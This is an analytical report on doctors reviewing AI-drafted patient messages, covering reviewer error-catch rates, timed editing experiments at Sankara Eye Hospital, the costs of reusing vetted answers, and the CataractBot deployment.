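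A fall in the catch rate matters more when reviewers start out catching most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, or caught about 88% of them. If reviewers of the older model had caught 90% of errors, they would have sent 6 faulty replies. With the new model, they would send just as many if their catch rate fell to 40%.

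| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Share caught | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (older model) | one third | 40 |
| 10 (newer model) | one tenth | 9 |
| 10 (newer model) | none | 10 |
| 60 (older model) | 90% | 6 |
| 10 (newer model) | 40% | 6 |

The numbers here are invented. Chen and colleagues' 7.1% consists of errors that doctors did notice, so multiplying it by MedStar's two-thirds would not show that almost 5% of replies would be dangerous. The formula applies only to replies that start from a draft. In five large US primary care networks, physicians used 8.6% to 10.9% of the drafts, according to AMIA's *Inbox and Asynchronous Care* (2026). If physicians used 10% of drafts, 40 faulty replies per thousand used drafts would be about four per thousand replies overall.

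Reviewers may become less vigilant as errors become rarer, but this is less certain than people often assume. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of this effect, and the MedStar team suggests it as one reason reviewers missed errors, since most of the drafts in its study were sound. But the team used a single error rate, so its study couldn't measure the effect. That would require giving comparable groups of reviewers the same kinds of error at different rates.

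A bigger weakness is that the calculation counts a misspelt drug name and a missed ketoacidosis as one error each. If better models mostly eliminate the obvious mistakes, the nine errors that remain could do more harm than nine typical errors from the older model. The formula also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. In the newer-model example, the relaxed reviewers correct one draft per thousand, so if they also introduced errors into two correct drafts, patients would be better off without the review.

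### Remedies and the evidence for them

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue against relying on clinicians' vigilance and suggest designing systems to support it. Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight critical text such as medication names. This might have exposed the typing error, but it wouldn't have helped the child with ketoacidosis, because the draft had no sentence about ketoacidosis to highlight. The results from the 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training suggest that training alone doesn't solve the problem either.

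A doctor could instead decide how urgent a message is before seeing the draft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested something similar with pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 29 of 560 assessments, correct advice led the pathologist to fix a wrong judgement about whether the share was above 25%, while in 38, wrong advice led the pathologist to abandon a correct one. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Judging first therefore does not guarantee that a doctor will keep a correct judgement when the AI is wrong, though the study does not show how the same pathologists would have done if they had seen the AI's estimate at the start.

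**Audits.** A hospital can have a second reader check a sample of replies after they go out. Danielle Bitterman, who led the Boston study, calls for systems to monitor the models' quality, and says in Mass General Brigham's announcement that a human in the loop "isn't a single solution". When errors are rare, clinicians must read many replies to find each one. At nine faulty replies per thousand, a sample of 100 would contain about one. AI could read every reply instead. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions came close to physicians' ratings, but the researchers warn that a model checking another model may share its errors.

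The auditor also needs the patient's record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in 416 logs of an AI agent working on tasks in medical records. Six AI judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct logs. Together with a rule-based checker that could consult the full record, the judges detected 97% of the planted errors. The study tested agent tasks rather than letters to patients, and the rules may be harder to write for a question about nausea than for a skipped laboratory test.

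Stanford researchers built a checker that compares a draft reply with similar past messages and looks for 59 kinds of error before the reply is sent. It agreed with physicians on 50% of messages when it had the past messages and 33% when it didn't, according to AMIA. That is too low to replace a reviewer, but the checker might still help with omissions. The team explains in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) that omissions are hard to catch because busy clinicians have to look beyond the message and run through a checklist of their own.

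A service could plant known errors in the drafts and stop them before they reach a patient. The MedStar simulation is good evidence that this measures what share of errors reviewers catch, which can't be measured from ordinary logs. A useful estimate takes a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 33 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 42%, and ten tests would show very little about a single doctor. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert by exposing them to errors more often, but none of these experiments tried that.

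A Lancet viewpoint quoted by HIFA (2026) argues that human oversight often deteriorates into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". Sending a draft unchanged takes less effort than correcting it, and requiring a written reason for approval would reduce the difference. The nearest evidence concerns explanations supplied by the AI, and it isn't encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which visual explanations failed to cancel the effect of biased advice, and another in which a model's explanations, which contained errors, made physicians agree with it more. Doctors who have to write the reason themselves might think harder, or they might paste the same sentence every time.

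The time required is easier to estimate. If giving a reason takes ten seconds per draft, it adds almost three hours per thousand drafts. If that raised the catch rate from one in ten to one in three, with ten faulty drafts per thousand, reviewers would catch two or three more errors, each taking a little over an hour of a doctor's time. That is worthwhile for a missed ketoacidosis but not for a typing error, so it would make sense to require a reason only when the patient reports symptoms or asks about a drug.

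## Timed experiments on the cost of one checked answer

Each safeguard for reviewers adds a few seconds to every check, so a service needs to know how long a check takes. Hospital logs give only a rough estimate, because the time recorded for a message may include opening the chart or ordering a test. An experiment at Sankara Eye Hospital in India came closer to isolating the time spent answering. In June and July 2025, Sharma and colleagues timed nine ophthalmologists there as they answered common questions about cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens.

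### Three ways to answer the same question

The doctors averaged almost 12 years of experience, and each performed at least ten cataract operations a week. The 144 questions came from a deployment of CataractBot, a chatbot for cataract patients. Doctors answered each question in three ways. In the writing condition, the doctor typed an answer into an empty box. In direct editing, the box contained a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the doctor could edit or submit unchanged. In the third condition, the doctor could change the draft only by typing instructions, such as "remove the first sentence". The model then rewrote the text and highlighted its changes.

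The doctors worked in three groups of three, so each question got one answer by each method and no doctor saw the same question twice. Each doctor wrote 16 answers per method, for a total of 432. Doctors could pause the on-screen timer only for interruptions.

| | Writing | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, all answers | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Drafts the doctor changed | no draft | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
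| Average time, changed drafts | no draft | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average time, unchanged drafts | no draft | 21 s | 25 s |
| Average length of the answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The times for unchanged drafts are not in the paper but follow from its other figures. They show where the saving came from. Direct editing took little more than half as long as writing, but almost all of that gain came from drafts the doctors left alone. When they did change a draft, they needed 50.2 seconds, about as long as writing an answer from scratch. (The comparison is not exact, since doctors probably edited the drafts for harder questions.)

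If a fraction *p* of drafts needs editing, the average handling time in seconds is therefore roughly

t = 21 + 29p.

At Sankara *p* was 0.236, which reproduces the 27.9 seconds. At *p* = 1 the time rises to 50 seconds, no faster than writing the answer. This partly explains why hospitals saved so little time in live pilots, where Guo and colleagues found that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. In Dartmouth's article, Tim Burdick's colleagues put the time saved at about 25% on shorter messages, and Burdick thinks that a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft may lose time.

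The 21 seconds are also suspiciously short. An unchanged draft was about 60 words long and takes around 14 seconds to read, which leaves seven seconds to read the question, decide whether the answer is right and click. An experienced surgeon may need no longer for "Can I swim?", but direct editing may have been fast partly because the drafts got only a quick look. By contrast, the three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) verified everything in the AI-written reports they reviewed on 24 patients with chronic diseases, so they noticed no real saving in time even though they changed only about 8% of the text.

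### Ratings for accuracy, completeness and harm

After the timed sessions, two doctors from another group rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how it was written. Answers that began as AI drafts scored significantly better on all three than answers the doctors wrote themselves. Answers revised by instructing the model were rated significantly less likely to cause harm than those edited directly, but the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy or completeness. When a patient asked about rest after surgery, one answer that scored badly for both accuracy and harm advised resuming daily activities and mentioned no limits.

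Sharma and colleagues give significance tests but no average scores, so the size of these differences is unknown. The counts of harmful ratings are also small, and a difference of 7 to 5 could easily be due to chance. The statistical difference was clearest for completeness, as expected when the typical handwritten answer is about 15 words long and the others are four times as long. None of the raters were patients, and the blinding was weak because a rater who saw one short answer and two long ones could guess that the short one was handwritten.

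Nobody rated the untouched drafts as a separate group either. About three-quarters of the answers in the direct-editing condition were untouched drafts, so their good ratings mostly reflect GPT-4o's writing. The experiment shows that doctors with a draft gave better answers than doctors without one, in about half the time, but it can't show how much the doctors added to the drafts, which is what a hospital pays for when it buys a review.

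### What the doctors changed

Sharma and colleagues sorted the edits from both AI conditions into 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Most edits therefore shortened the drafts or added missing detail. Doctors corrected something they thought wrong or ambiguous in fewer than one draft in ten, even if every correction was in a different draft.

Some of those corrections were important. One doctor corrected GPT-4o's claim that surgeons do not put a needle into the eye during cataract surgery, because some steps do use needles. Another draft included an instruction to eat nothing for six hours beforehand, which suits general anaesthesia. Surgeons usually remove cataracts under local anaesthesia, and the doctor wanted only two hours of fasting, with a light breakfast allowed. Doctors also replaced cautious wording with plain answers, such as "no, not for the first month"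 to the question about swimming, and almost always deleted the closing advice to consult a doctor.

Many edits adapted the text to India. The researchers' prompt did not mention the country, so doctors converted dollars to rupees, replaced the named surgical technique with one more common locally, and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. None of these edits depends on the patient, so the hospital could put such facts into the prompt, or a doctor could correct the answer once and store it. A service that sends every new draft to a doctor pays for the same correction each time the model repeats the mistake.

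Instructing the model was slower mainly because doctors needed several attempts. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and two answers took seven each. In five cases the model made the wrong change, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. Even so, doctors rated this method the least mentally and physically demanding. The model fitted new points into the text and fixed the grammar, whereas nine directly edited answers contained informal phrasing or mistakes in punctuation or grammar. Three doctors did a session on their phones, contrary to the study's instructions, and all three preferred instructing the model there because moving a cursor around a small screen is tedious. Handling time therefore leaves out part of the doctor's effort, and a hospital that chose the fastest method would be choosing one that its staff found more tiring.

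### Standard answers and personal answers

The doctors disagreed about whether patients should all get the same answer. Some preferred to write their own because they adjust what they say to the patient's age, education and where the patient lives. One said advice about swimming should differ because a patient from a village may swim in a well and a patient from the city in a pool. Others liked the consistency of the drafts. One surgeon might tell patients to come back the day after surgery and another the next week, but a hospital would rather have everyone say one week.

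Doctors settled some of these differences without discussion by accepting what the draft said. One doctor normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left unchanged a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. It is also a weak kind of approval. If the hospital stored and reused that answer, later patients would be told to wait one week, even though the doctor who approved it normally recommends two.

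Vetting an answer for reuse therefore takes more than one quick reading, because someone has to establish what the hospital's surgeons agree on and which patients the answer doesn't cover. This takes longer than checking a reply to one person, and the extra time has to be weighed against the checks that reuse saves.

### The price of a usable question-answer pair

An answer library also needs questions for the software to match, and someone has to check that each question belongs with its answer. *RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports what this kind of work cost. It used recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England, as the answers. Six people at British medical schools or in their first year as doctors wrote 1,150 questions that these recommendations answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 100,000 more for $14.

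Four of the six then checked 800 of the human-written pairs and 400 of the model's, without knowing which were which. They counted a pair as "ideal" if the question was completely plausible for a doctor to ask in practice and the recommendation completely answered it.

| Who wrote the questions | Writing, per pair | Checking, per pair | Share ideal | Cost per ideal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and junior doctors | $2.55 | $1.21 | 22.2% | $17 |
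| GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.001 | $1.21 | 13.0% | $9 |

The last column is the cost of writing and checking a pair, divided by the share of pairs that passed. For the model, the figures in Kell and colleagues' table give $9 per ideal pair, although they give $12 in their discussion. Almost all of the $9 went on checking, because the model wrote questions for almost nothing. 13% of its pairs passed, so the checkers had to read nearly eight to find one worth keeping.

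These prices don't apply directly to a patient service. The questions imitate those of clinicians, such as which drug to use first for heart failure, whereas a patient might ask whether they can wash their hair. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model would surely produce more usable pairs. At a yield of 50%, the cost would fall to $2.42. But it can't fall below $1.21 while a person checks every pair, and that figure is already based on the wages of students and very junior doctors. The checkers also often disagreed about whether a recommendation fully answered the question (kappa was 0.22 for the model's pairs and 0.37 for the human-written ones), so other checkers might have kept a rather different set.

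Kell and colleagues suggest cutting the cost with automatic verification. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about European heart guidelines and uses AI to verify the claims in its answers, at $0.0165 per question for each version tested. When people audited 606 claims that the verifier had flagged, they found that 235 were false alarms. A second AI judge, at less than a cent per judgement, accepted 122 of those 235 claims and confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors. Flagging only the claims that both AIs reject would remove about half of the false alarms but miss 50 of the real errors the verifier had found.

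### How often an answer has to be reused

Let *w* be the reviewer's wage per second and *t* the handling time for one reviewed draft. A live check then costs

w × t.

For a vetted answer, let *T* be the total time to write, approve and maintain it, *n* the number of times the service uses it, and *m* the cost of matching it to one new message. Each use costs

(w × T)/n + m.

Ignoring *m* for the moment, reuse is cheaper once *n* exceeds *T*/*t*. The wage cancels out if the same kind of clinician does both jobs. If a vetted answer takes a clinician five minutes over its lifetime (*T* = 300 seconds) and a live check takes Sankara's 27.9 seconds (*t*), the ratio is 10.75, so reuse is cheaper from the 11th use. At an assumed $100 an hour, a live check costs about $0.78 and the vetted answer costs $8.33, or about 8 cents per patient after 100 uses.

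The five minutes are a guess, and probably low for an answer that must hold for everyone. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians validated lists of criteria for grading AI output on particular patient cases. They spent 17.7 minutes on each list that passed, or $29.50 at the same $100 an hour. Approving a paragraph about swimming is simpler than validating such a list, but agreeing on the paragraph with eight colleagues might not be. The table shows how many uses it takes for reuse to become cheaper at different values of *T* and *t*.

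| Time for the vetted answer | Live check without edits (21 s) | Sankara average (27.9 s) | Live check with edits (50.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 uses | 11 uses | 6 uses |
| 15 minutes | 43 uses | 33 uses | 18 uses |
| 17.7 minutes | 51 uses | 39 uses | 22 uses |

Reuse recovers the time spent on a stored answer soonest for questions that the model keeps getting slightly wrong, because each reuse spares the reviewer a correction as well as a reading. If better models produce drafts that rarely need changes, a live check takes little longer than reading the draft, and a stored answer needs more uses to recover the time spent on it.

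Handling times are much longer in real inboxes. NYU Tandon reports a median of 331 seconds for replies that began as drafts. Using that median as *t*, with *T* at 300 seconds, would wrongly suggest that a vetted answer saves time overall on its first use. Messages take that long partly because the clinician has to look something up or make a decision about one patient, and a stored answer can't do either. The right *t* is the time a clinician would have spent on the messages that a stored answer could have handled, which is probably much nearer to Sankara's figure.

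Wages affect the break-even point when the person who approves stored answers is paid differently from the person who would have checked drafts. *Empowering Care Teams* (2024) examined 500 message threads from patients to cancer doctors at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Only 26.8% needed an oncologist. A nurse could have handled another 38.2%, and a medical assistant 28.4%. If a specialist at $100 an hour approves the stored answers and a nurse at $50 an hour would have checked the drafts, the break-even point doubles from 11 uses to 22.

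Matching costs matter little at US wages. With *m* at two cents per message, the vetted answer still saves money from the 12th use. If the service also stored five checked phrasings of the question, at RealMedQA's $1.21 each, the vetted answer would cost about $14 and save money from the 20th use. But if *m* is larger than *w* × *t*, the vetted answer never becomes cheaper, however often it is reused. This could happen where clinicians earn little and the service runs several AI checks on every match.

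### Published costs in dollars

Studies rarely give a price for checking one message. The nearest figures come from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions collected from community health workers in Rwanda. General practitioners earned $5.43 and senior nurses $3.80 for each answer they wrote, while a model's answer in English cost about a third of a cent. Expert evaluators earned $9.17 per question, more than the people who wrote the answers.

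That is twelve times the Sankara estimate, but for each question the evaluators scored six answers on 11 scales and discussed any large disagreements with a colleague. Rutunda and colleagues therefore assume that routine checking would cost a tenth as much, or $0.92, close to the $0.78 derived from Sankara's times and an American wage. Even at that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. They conclude that human evaluation cannot be the long-term safeguard and that automated methods have to take over much of the checking.

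*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in Kenya a doctor's answer to a nurse's question costs about $3.35, while a model's costs one or two cents. The doctors wrote by hand and typically took 10 to 15 minutes per answer, which works out to roughly $13 to $20 an hour. At that rate, Sankara's 27.9 seconds would cost between 10 and 16 cents.

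For Rwanda's health workers, this would bring the annual bill down to around $2 million. But their questions describe a patient's age, symptoms and history, and 28 seconds is hardly enough to read some of them. Such questions also differ too much for an answer library to cover more than a fraction. If a library of 1,000 answers could handle one question in ten, it would still save about $1.4 million a year at Rutunda and colleagues' $0.92, while approving the answers at the full $9.17 each would cost about $9,000.

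American patients sometimes pay for messages themselves. *Use of Patient Portal Messaging and Self-Reported Copays Among US Adults* cites estimates of $14 to $40 per message when insurance doesn't cover it. These are prices for messages that a hospital bills as medical care, and they don't measure the cost of the clinician's time. US billing rules require five minutes of work, which would cost $8.33 at $100 an hour.

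### Costs outside the formula

**False matches.** The formula counts a stored answer sent to the wrong patient as a success. To include the harm this causes, let *f* be the share of patients whom reuse harms but a live check would have protected, and *h* the average cost of that harm. Each use then costs (w × T)/n + m + f × h. Even if an answer is reused many times, *f* × *h* must stay below $0.78 for reuse to cost less than checking every draft. If the average harm costs $50, say for an extra visit, the limit is about one harmed patient in 65. If it costs $500, perhaps because the hospital has to cancel an operation, the limit is about one in 650. The comparison should also include the errors that reviewers miss, which the planted-error experiments show may not be rare. Harm such as the loss of an eye is hard to express in dollars, and a service may reasonably refuse to reuse answers to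 questions that carry such a risk.

Only uses before the next review count towards *n*. If an answer needs 11 uses to break even and stays valid for two years, one patient has to ask the question about every nine weeks. If the hospital changes its eye drops after a month, 11 patients have to ask within that month. Maintenance takes the same amount of time whether or not anyone asks, so a library full of unused answers keeps taking up clinicians' time.

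Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a year. Twenty common questions account for 25 messages each, and the other 500 messages each ask a different, rare question. Checking a draft for every message would cost $775. Storing answers to the 20 common questions and checking drafts for the rest would cost about $554. Storing an answer to every question would cost more than $4,300, over five times as much as checking every draft.

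The share of common questions varies a lot between services. Among 163 patient questions in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a model judged that only 14, or 8.6%, could be answered from general medical knowledge alone. The other 149 needed information from the patient's own record, such as a test result. A hospital with a similar mix of questions would save at most a few per cent of its review time by reusing stored answers, however little time each reuse took. Patients preparing for the same operation probably ask far more questions that can share an answer.

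The formula leaves out the cost of patients' waiting time. If a service valued that time at ten cents an hour, a nine-hour wait would cost $0.90, more than the check itself. The Sankara doctors also answered questions one after another in long sessions, so the experiment's timer did not count the extra time a doctor loses picking up the phone and returning to work when checking a single draft between operations.

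A service can save some of this time by checking drafts live at first and storing an answer only when a second or third patient asks the same question, rather than guessing in advance which questions will be common. By then the doctor has already done part of the work and only has to make the text correct for other patients. If that takes another minute, three further uses make up for it at Sankara's average. If the doctor's correction was already general, like the change from dollars to rupees, the stored answer can start saving time with the next patient who asks.

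## CataractBot: doctors' corrections become answers for later patients

CataractBot, the source of the questions in the Sankara experiment, stores doctors' corrections to use for later patients. Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital built it for people having cataract surgery and the relatives who accompany them, whom the hospital calls attendants. A model writes each reply from the hospital's documents, and a staff member checks the reply after the patient has received it. Any correction can become part of those documents. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and a pilot with 49 patients and attendants. A larger deployment ran from December 2023 to May 2024.

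### One question about washing hair

*Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a March 2026 talk by Ho and Jain, gives the example of a patient who asks on WhatsApp when she can wash her hair after the operation. In the 2024 system, GPT-4 classifies the question as medical. Software then fetches the three closest passages from the hospital's guidelines, consent forms and other documents, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. If the passages don't contain the answer, it replies that it doesn't know. In the talk's example, the patient is told she can wash her hair after three days. A question mark next to the message means nobody has checked it yet.

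The surgeon who will operate on the patient receives her question, the answer and a few details such as her age, then taps "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the answer is "accurate and complete". A "Yes" turns the question mark into a green tick, while a "No" shows the patient a red cross and a message asking her to wait for a correction. The surgeon can write the correction in shorthand, such as "2 wks". GPT-4 merges this with its first answer, and the patient receives a full sentence, marked with the green tick, advising her not to wash her hair for two weeks.

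The surgeon doesn't see the merged text, which saves a second check but means that nobody reads the exact wording before the patient does. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, found that GPT-4 had included the correction properly in all 60 merged answers they examined. A failure rate of a few per cent could still produce no failures in a sample of 60.

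If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor, the escalation doctor. After six hours both get a reminder, and three times a day they get a list of all overdue questions. Questions about scheduling or insurance follow the same steps but go to patient coordinators, the staff who arrange the operations.

At 8 p.m., a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet with the questions and corrected answers. The surgeon decides which pairs could help other patients and edits them if necessary. At 3 a.m., software adds the approved pairs to an FAQ document, which the developers instructed GPT-4 to prefer over the other documents. When another patient asks whether she can shampoo her hair, GPT-4 can base its answer on the stored one.

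In the 2024 system, GPT-4 wrote a new reply each time instead of sending the vetted answer from the stored pair word for word. Each reply then went to a surgeon for checking. A stored answer could therefore save the surgeon from having to correct a reply, but the surgeon still had to check it.

### What the staff approved in 24 weeks

The coordinators at the Bangalore hospital signed up 550 people, of whom 154 patients and 164 attendants used CataractBot. These 318 people sent 1,992 messages, including 195 that were small talk. The replies to the other 1,797 went to five doctors and two coordinators. *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, breaks the results down by the kind of question and reply.

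| CataractBot's reply | Replies | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with an answer | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical, "I don't know" | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical, with an answer | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Logistical, "I don't know" | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |
| Total | 1,797 | 1,347 | 319 | 131 |

In the study's main result, doctors marked 84.52% of medical answers (1,065 of the 1,260 they judged) as accurate and complete. The 1,065 include 32 replies in which CataractBot said it didn't know. Excluding all replies of that kind, doctors approved 1,033 of 1,145, or 90.2%. Across both kinds of question, staff approved 1,347 of 1,797 replies, or 75.0%, not the 75.96% reported in the 2024 paper.

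These approval rates may overstate accuracy. A surgeon could approve a reply with one tap, and no second doctor rechecked the approved replies. Reviewers in the MedStar simulation missed most of the planted errors, so some of the 1,065 approved replies may well have contained mistakes.

Sachdeva and colleagues found five replies with hallucinations, meaning information that was not in the passages the software had fetched. When one patient wrote just "Reports?", for example, CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports. Five is very few for a model from 2023, probably in large part because CataractBot was instructed to use only the hospital's documents. That instruction also led it to reply "I don't know" 241 times.

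An answer can also be wrong even when it follows its documents. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a stored answer in which the hospital's phone number had an extra digit, and CataractBot gave that number to three people before anyone fixed it. Unlike a mistake in a draft reviewed for one patient, a mistake in the library can reach every patient who asks until someone notices.

During the deployment, doctors added new information in 65.85% of their medical corrections and changed a fact in 7.8% (about 15 corrections). Many of these factual changes reflected the surgeon's own preference. For example, CataractBot told one patient to continue a normal diet after surgery, but the surgeon advised avoiding oily food because it might cause coughing and strain the eyes.

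### Waiting time and handling time

CataractBot replied in about nine seconds, but expert review of its answers took 160 minutes on average. Approvals took 159 minutes and rejections 163, so the wait hardly depended on whether the answer was approved. Most of the delay was probably time before a reviewer looked at their phone. Doctors in the pilot told Ramjee and colleagues that they rarely checked their phones on operating days. In the deployment, 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to the escalation staff.

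The correction arrived an average of 1.59 minutes after someone tapped "No", so a patient had a wrong or incomplete answer for about two hours and 44 minutes before receiving the corrected version. That delay hardly matters for a question about washing hair, but one attendant in the pilot had a question about eye drops due every two hours and pointed out that an answer after more than two hours defeats the purpose.

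Ramjee and colleagues considered holding back every reply until a doctor checked it. The hospital's staff thought patients would then phone repeatedly or search the internet, so the developers chose to show unchecked replies at once. They suggest that withholding replies might suit cancer treatment, where patients may care more about accuracy than speed.

The study does not report how long approvals took. In the pilot, the senior surgeon, who also managed the library and helped write the paper, guessed that it took "15-20 seconds to answer a question", which is close to the 21 seconds for unchanged drafts in the later Sankara experiment. The 1.59 minutes for a correction was measured from the tap to the message, so it includes any interruption in between but not the reading beforehand.

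Some doctors saved time by passing easy medical questions to coordinators, such as what counts as a light meal before surgery. Doctors and coordinators redirected 112 questions to each other, nearly all from doctors to coordinators. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 of these and found that CataractBot had sorted all 60 correctly, so the doctors weren't correcting its mistakes. This delegation means that the person who approves a medical answer may not be a doctor.

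### How much work the stored answers saved

Staff approved 65.60% of replies during the first four weeks and 84.62% during the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing library.

That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the study had no control group. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by about eight points, so filling gaps in the documents can account for at most eight of the 19. Better answers may explain the rest, but staff may also have left fewer replies without a verdict or become more willing to approve them. One doctor in the pilot said the answers had improved and that "I am mostly just saying yes", but a doctor who had stopped reading carefully might say the same.

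If the library caused the entire rise in approval, it prevented about 168 rejections or missing verdicts. Staff failed to approve 450 of the 1,797 replies, compared with about 618 if approval had stayed at 65.60%. The senior surgeon added 205 answers to the library, so each one prevented, on average, less than one rejection or missing verdict during the study.

The library probably took slightly more working time than it saved during the study. Without it, correcting 168 replies at 1.59 minutes each would have taken about four and a half hours. The senior surgeon reviewed 290 pairs, which would have taken almost five hours at an assumed one minute each. Answers stored in the last weeks had little time to be reused, and the result would improve if the hospital kept the same answers for another year.

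Most of the work was checking replies, and storing more answers could not reduce it because every new reply still needed its own check. The senior surgeon guessed that each check took 15 to 20 seconds, which comes to around nine hours for all 1,797 replies.

### Few corrections suited other patients

Of the 290 pairs that the senior surgeon reviewed, 205 (70.7%) entered the library, or about one stored answer for every nine questions patients asked. The journal version gives an approval rate of 73.5% without explaining the difference. In the pilot, the surgeon had approved 72 of 91 pairs.

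The surgeon edited 104 of the 205, so about half the answers that had been good enough for one patient needed more work before others could use them. Most of these edits added information, and the stored versions were on average 84% longer than the originals. In 13% of the edits, the surgeon replaced dates, times or staff names with wording that would suit any patient.

Sometimes the surgeon simplified an answer instead. One attendant asked what the patient could do while recovering. The operating doctor said reading was fine if the existing glasses were comfortable, and if not, the patient could ask about temporary ones at the next visit. The surgeon reduced this to a stored answer that patients can resume reading. It is easier to understand, but no longer helps someone whose old glasses don't suit the new lens.

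Medical answers were easier to reuse than logistical ones. According to the journal version, doctors rejected 112 actual medical answers, and 78 of the corrected versions entered the library. Coordinators rejected 62 logistical answers, and only 25 of the corrected versions were added. Many logistical questions concern one person's appointment or insurance, so the answers don't help other patients.

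### Questions about a single patient

The developers kept CataractBot away from the hospital's records because they worried that a language model might leak personal data. So it could not tell patients when their operation would take place, which many of them wanted to know. On the day before surgery, when 38% of all logistical questions arrived, people asked about the schedule, got "I don't know" and tried again. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine of CataractBot's suggested questions. When staff replied by asking for the patient's hospital number, CataractBot could not connect the number to the earlier question and again answered "I don't know".

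Staff left 123 of the 529 logistical replies (23%) without a verdict, compared with 8 of the 1,268 medical ones. They also marked 18 replies as wrong without sending a correction. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentive, because an answer about one patient could not go into the library and so would not reduce staff's later work. The senior surgeon had warned during the pilot that very personal answers would add little to the library and might put doctors off using the system.

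The logs don't record why people ignored a message, though, and it may also have been because the questions came in a rush and many were repeats. The hospital was also supposed to phone attendants the day before surgery to confirm the time, so a coordinator may have seen no point in typing the same information. But an attendant still waiting for that call had no verified answer in the chat either.

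Even when a doctor responded, the answer was not always tailored to the patient. One doctor in the pilot complained that when patients asked what to eat before coming in, CataractBot didn't show whether they had diabetes or high blood pressure. The sign-up form had a field for such details, but nobody in the pilot had filled it in. The escalation doctor might never have met the patient and could only give generic advice. When an attendant asked whether an operation could wait until February, the doctor replied "Please come and check". The attendant was annoyed because the patient had already had a full examination and another trip would take two or three hours.

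Sachdeva and colleagues propose letting CataractBot query the hospital's patient management system. Five of the six staff in the pilot supported giving it access to patient data, but two doctors doubted that a language model could make sense of a complicated record. Looking up the time of an operation is much simpler, and the hospital could allow it without giving the bot access to the medical history. Among patients and attendants, eight wanted precise, personal answers, while three were glad that CataractBot could not see medical records.

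A generic answer can sometimes help with a personal question. An attendant asked whether the patient would have local or general anaesthesia, and CataractBot couldn't answer. The attendant later said the bot could have replied that 99% of the hospital's cataract operations use local anaesthesia. A library could store that answer if it included a note telling patients to confirm with the hospital which type they will have.

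### Ten days or two weeks

A different problem arose when surgeons disagreed about how long patients should wait before washing their hair. During the deployment, CataractBot told someone to wait ten days, and a surgeon approved the answer. Another surgeon later rejected the same advice and wrote that two weeks would be ideal. The senior surgeon also added this correction to the library. From then on, CataractBot's answers varied between ten days, two weeks and "10-14 days", and individual surgeons kept correcting them to whatever they preferred.

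Each of these corrections could go into the library and make the next answer even less predictable. GPT-4 wrote its answers from three passages, according to the journal version, so the advice could depend on which passages the software retrieved. The instruction to prefer the FAQ document evidently didn't settle which advice GPT-4 gave. The senior surgeon could have noticed the conflict, but Sachdeva and colleagues indicate that people in this role lacked a clear overview of the library's contents.

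In another case, the operating doctor and the senior surgeon disagreed. An attendant asked when she could use a sewing machine after the operation, and the doctor told her to wait a month. The senior surgeon changed this to "around 3 weeks" for the library. People who asked later could therefore get different advice from hers, though doctors had approved both answers.

Sachdeva and colleagues don't describe any harm from these contradictions or say which waiting time is medically better. Four extra days without washing one's hair may matter very little. But a patient who gets two different answers from the same hospital has reason to doubt both, and surgeons waste time correcting each other. A better model could detect that two stored answers conflict, but it would still need to be told which surgeon to follow.

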